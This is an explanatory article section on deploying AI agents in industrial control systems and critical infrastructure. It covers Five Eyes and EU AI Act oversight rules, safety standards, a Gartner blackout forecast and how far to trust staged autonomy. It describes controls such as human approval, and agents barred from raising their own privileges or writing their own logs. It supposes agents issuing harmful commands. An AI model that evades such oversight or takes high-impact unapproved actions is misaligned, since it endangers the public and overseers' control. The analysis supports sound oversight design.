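The term "safety decision" is open to interpretation. It clearly covers tripping a burner, but it could also cover raising a feed setpoint to increase output. That change has a commercial purpose, but in the cooled reactor it can contribute to a runaway. A cautious plant would classify a command by its possible effects, whatever the agent's reason for giving it. Many setpoint changes would then count as safety decisions unless a separate system keeps them within safe limits.

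In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance, led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, it advises organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency.

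ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval for actions that have a large impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. Organizations should give agents more autonomy in stages and withdraw it after failures. The agencies also recommend STPA, a hazard analysis method, because many risks come from interactions between components.

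They also suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, with a person added for high-risk ones. Joint approval by agents is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds if the agents are copies of one model.

The May Five Eyes guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for OT. Its advice on reversibility still applies to plants, perhaps more strongly. Both documents are voluntary. The December guidance says so explicitly, and the May guidance describes itself as general material that is not legal advice.

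### Binding rules and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law on AI in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk if their failure could endanger people's lives and health. The category covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants as such. AI in a chemical plant may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

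The Act does not make clear which agents count as safety components. Its 2024 text includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover an agent that sets the pressure in a gas network. But an explanatory passage describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not needed for it to function. An agent that runs the network every day fits that description poorly, even though it could do more damage than a faulty fire alarm.

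The Act requires systems that do fall into the category to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it in a safe state. These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, an amendment has postponed the rules for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

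Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's harmonized standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Another drawback of the delay is that companies may install agents in their plants before they know what the standards will require.

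International standards also have gaps. CISA notes that current AI standards mostly suit IT. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above. *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report published in 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known methods are sufficient. An agent built on a large language model seems closest to the third class. The report also describes using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them, though companies would have to comply only if a law or contract required it.

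In the United States, existing rules that were not written for AI agents still constrain them. The federal rule on management of change covers changes to hazardous chemical processes, whether a person or an agent proposes them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid require certified staff in real-time control positions and authorization of software changes on the more important control systems. A utility would therefore have to authorize an agent's software before installing it on one of those systems, but not necessarily each command the agent sends.

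Nuclear rules are stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. That rule covers people, and reactors have long had automatic control and shutdown systems, so it does not establish what an agent may do. But before installing an agent, the company running a plant would have to assess whether the change needs the commission's approval. The commission's 2023 plan for AI describes levels of autonomy, from software that assists human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention, and the commission expects higher levels to require more scrutiny. A 2025 executive order requires the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the details may change.

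### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The research and advisory company Gartner predicted in February 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested the cause could be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's main example, a model that balances a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects areas from the grid.

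This is a plausible way for a shutdown to happen, but the announcement gave no probability and no data for calculating one. It also didn't define "shut down", which could mean an hour without power in one region or a national blackout lasting days. The prediction covers all kinds of AI, including forecasting models that grid companies have used for years, so it could come true without an agent being involved.

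Simple arithmetic shows how high the risk would have to be. The G20 has 19 member countries, apart from the European Union and the African Union. If the deadline is the end of 2028, the forecast covers about three years, or 57 country-years. For at least one shutdown to be as likely as not, each country would need a yearly risk *r* that satisfies:

(1 − *r*)⁵⁷ = 0.5

This gives *r* ≈ 1.2%, or one shutdown per country about every 82 years. If the deadline is the start of 2028, the figure is about 1.8%. Neither rate is absurd, since large blackouts from all causes happen more often than that in some countries. But AI would have to cause these shutdowns, and there is little public evidence that it has much unattended control over national systems. The forecast therefore depends on fast adoption. Gartner also sells advice about such risks. Its recommendations, which include a secure manual override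 and testing on digital twins, are sensible whether or not the forecast is right.

### Sabotage and neglected maintenance

Some specialists consider other dangers more urgent. In the World Economic Forum article, Robert M. Lee of Dragos cites his company's finding that attackers are already operating inside industrial systems, and argues that owners need to see what is happening on their networks before they add AI. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, is mainly about attackers who use AI. It calls for making operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. Both views come from companies that sell industrial security, but the threat they describe is well documented.

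Physical sabotage and poor maintenance can disrupt essential services without any AI involvement. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for several days. Earlier that year, flooding and years of neglect caused a water treatment plant in Jackson, Mississippi, to fail, leaving about 150,000 people without safe running water.

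These events are much better evidence of present danger than anything agents have done in OT. They do not show that agents will remain a smaller danger, because few agents have had the authority to cause a comparable failure. The priorities also overlap, since a stuck gauge or a fouled heat exchanger is dangerous under any controller. A plant with a limited budget should probably repair its gauges before it buys an agent.

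### How much autonomy to allow

The Five Eyes agencies would confine agents to low-risk tasks for now. Vendors tend to favour increasing autonomy in stages, under controls they already trust. Yokogawa and its customer took this approach at Yokkaichi, and Siemens Energy's Mark Robens likewise puts trusted control first.

The two positions overlap, since the agencies also recommend increasing autonomy in stages and vendors accept the need for separate protection. They disagree mainly about how far a good record at one stage justifies moving to the next. Suppose an agent makes 288 recommendations a day for six months, about 52,000 in all, and none is dangerous. By the rule of three, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 17,000 is dangerous. At the same pace, that rate would still allow about one dangerous command every two months. Such a record could justify letting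 the agent act within strict external limits, but not removing those limits.

The trial also has to resemble autonomous operation. Operators in the trial reject or adjust some recommendations, so the agent never encounters the results of its worst choices. Once it acts directly, it may reach conditions that did not arise in the trial.

In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) focus more on when to build in protection than on whether to adopt AI. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They warn that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They want resilience measures in place now, before changing direction becomes prohibitively costly.

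This argument is stronger for infrastructure than for a single agent. A plant can usually switch off one agent and return to its old controls. That becomes much harder after the company has retired those controls, redesigned the process around the agent and let its experienced operators go. Each of those decisions may save money, and there may be no safety rule against them. A company that wants to keep manual fallback has to budget for it as part of the agent's cost, even in years when nobody uses it.
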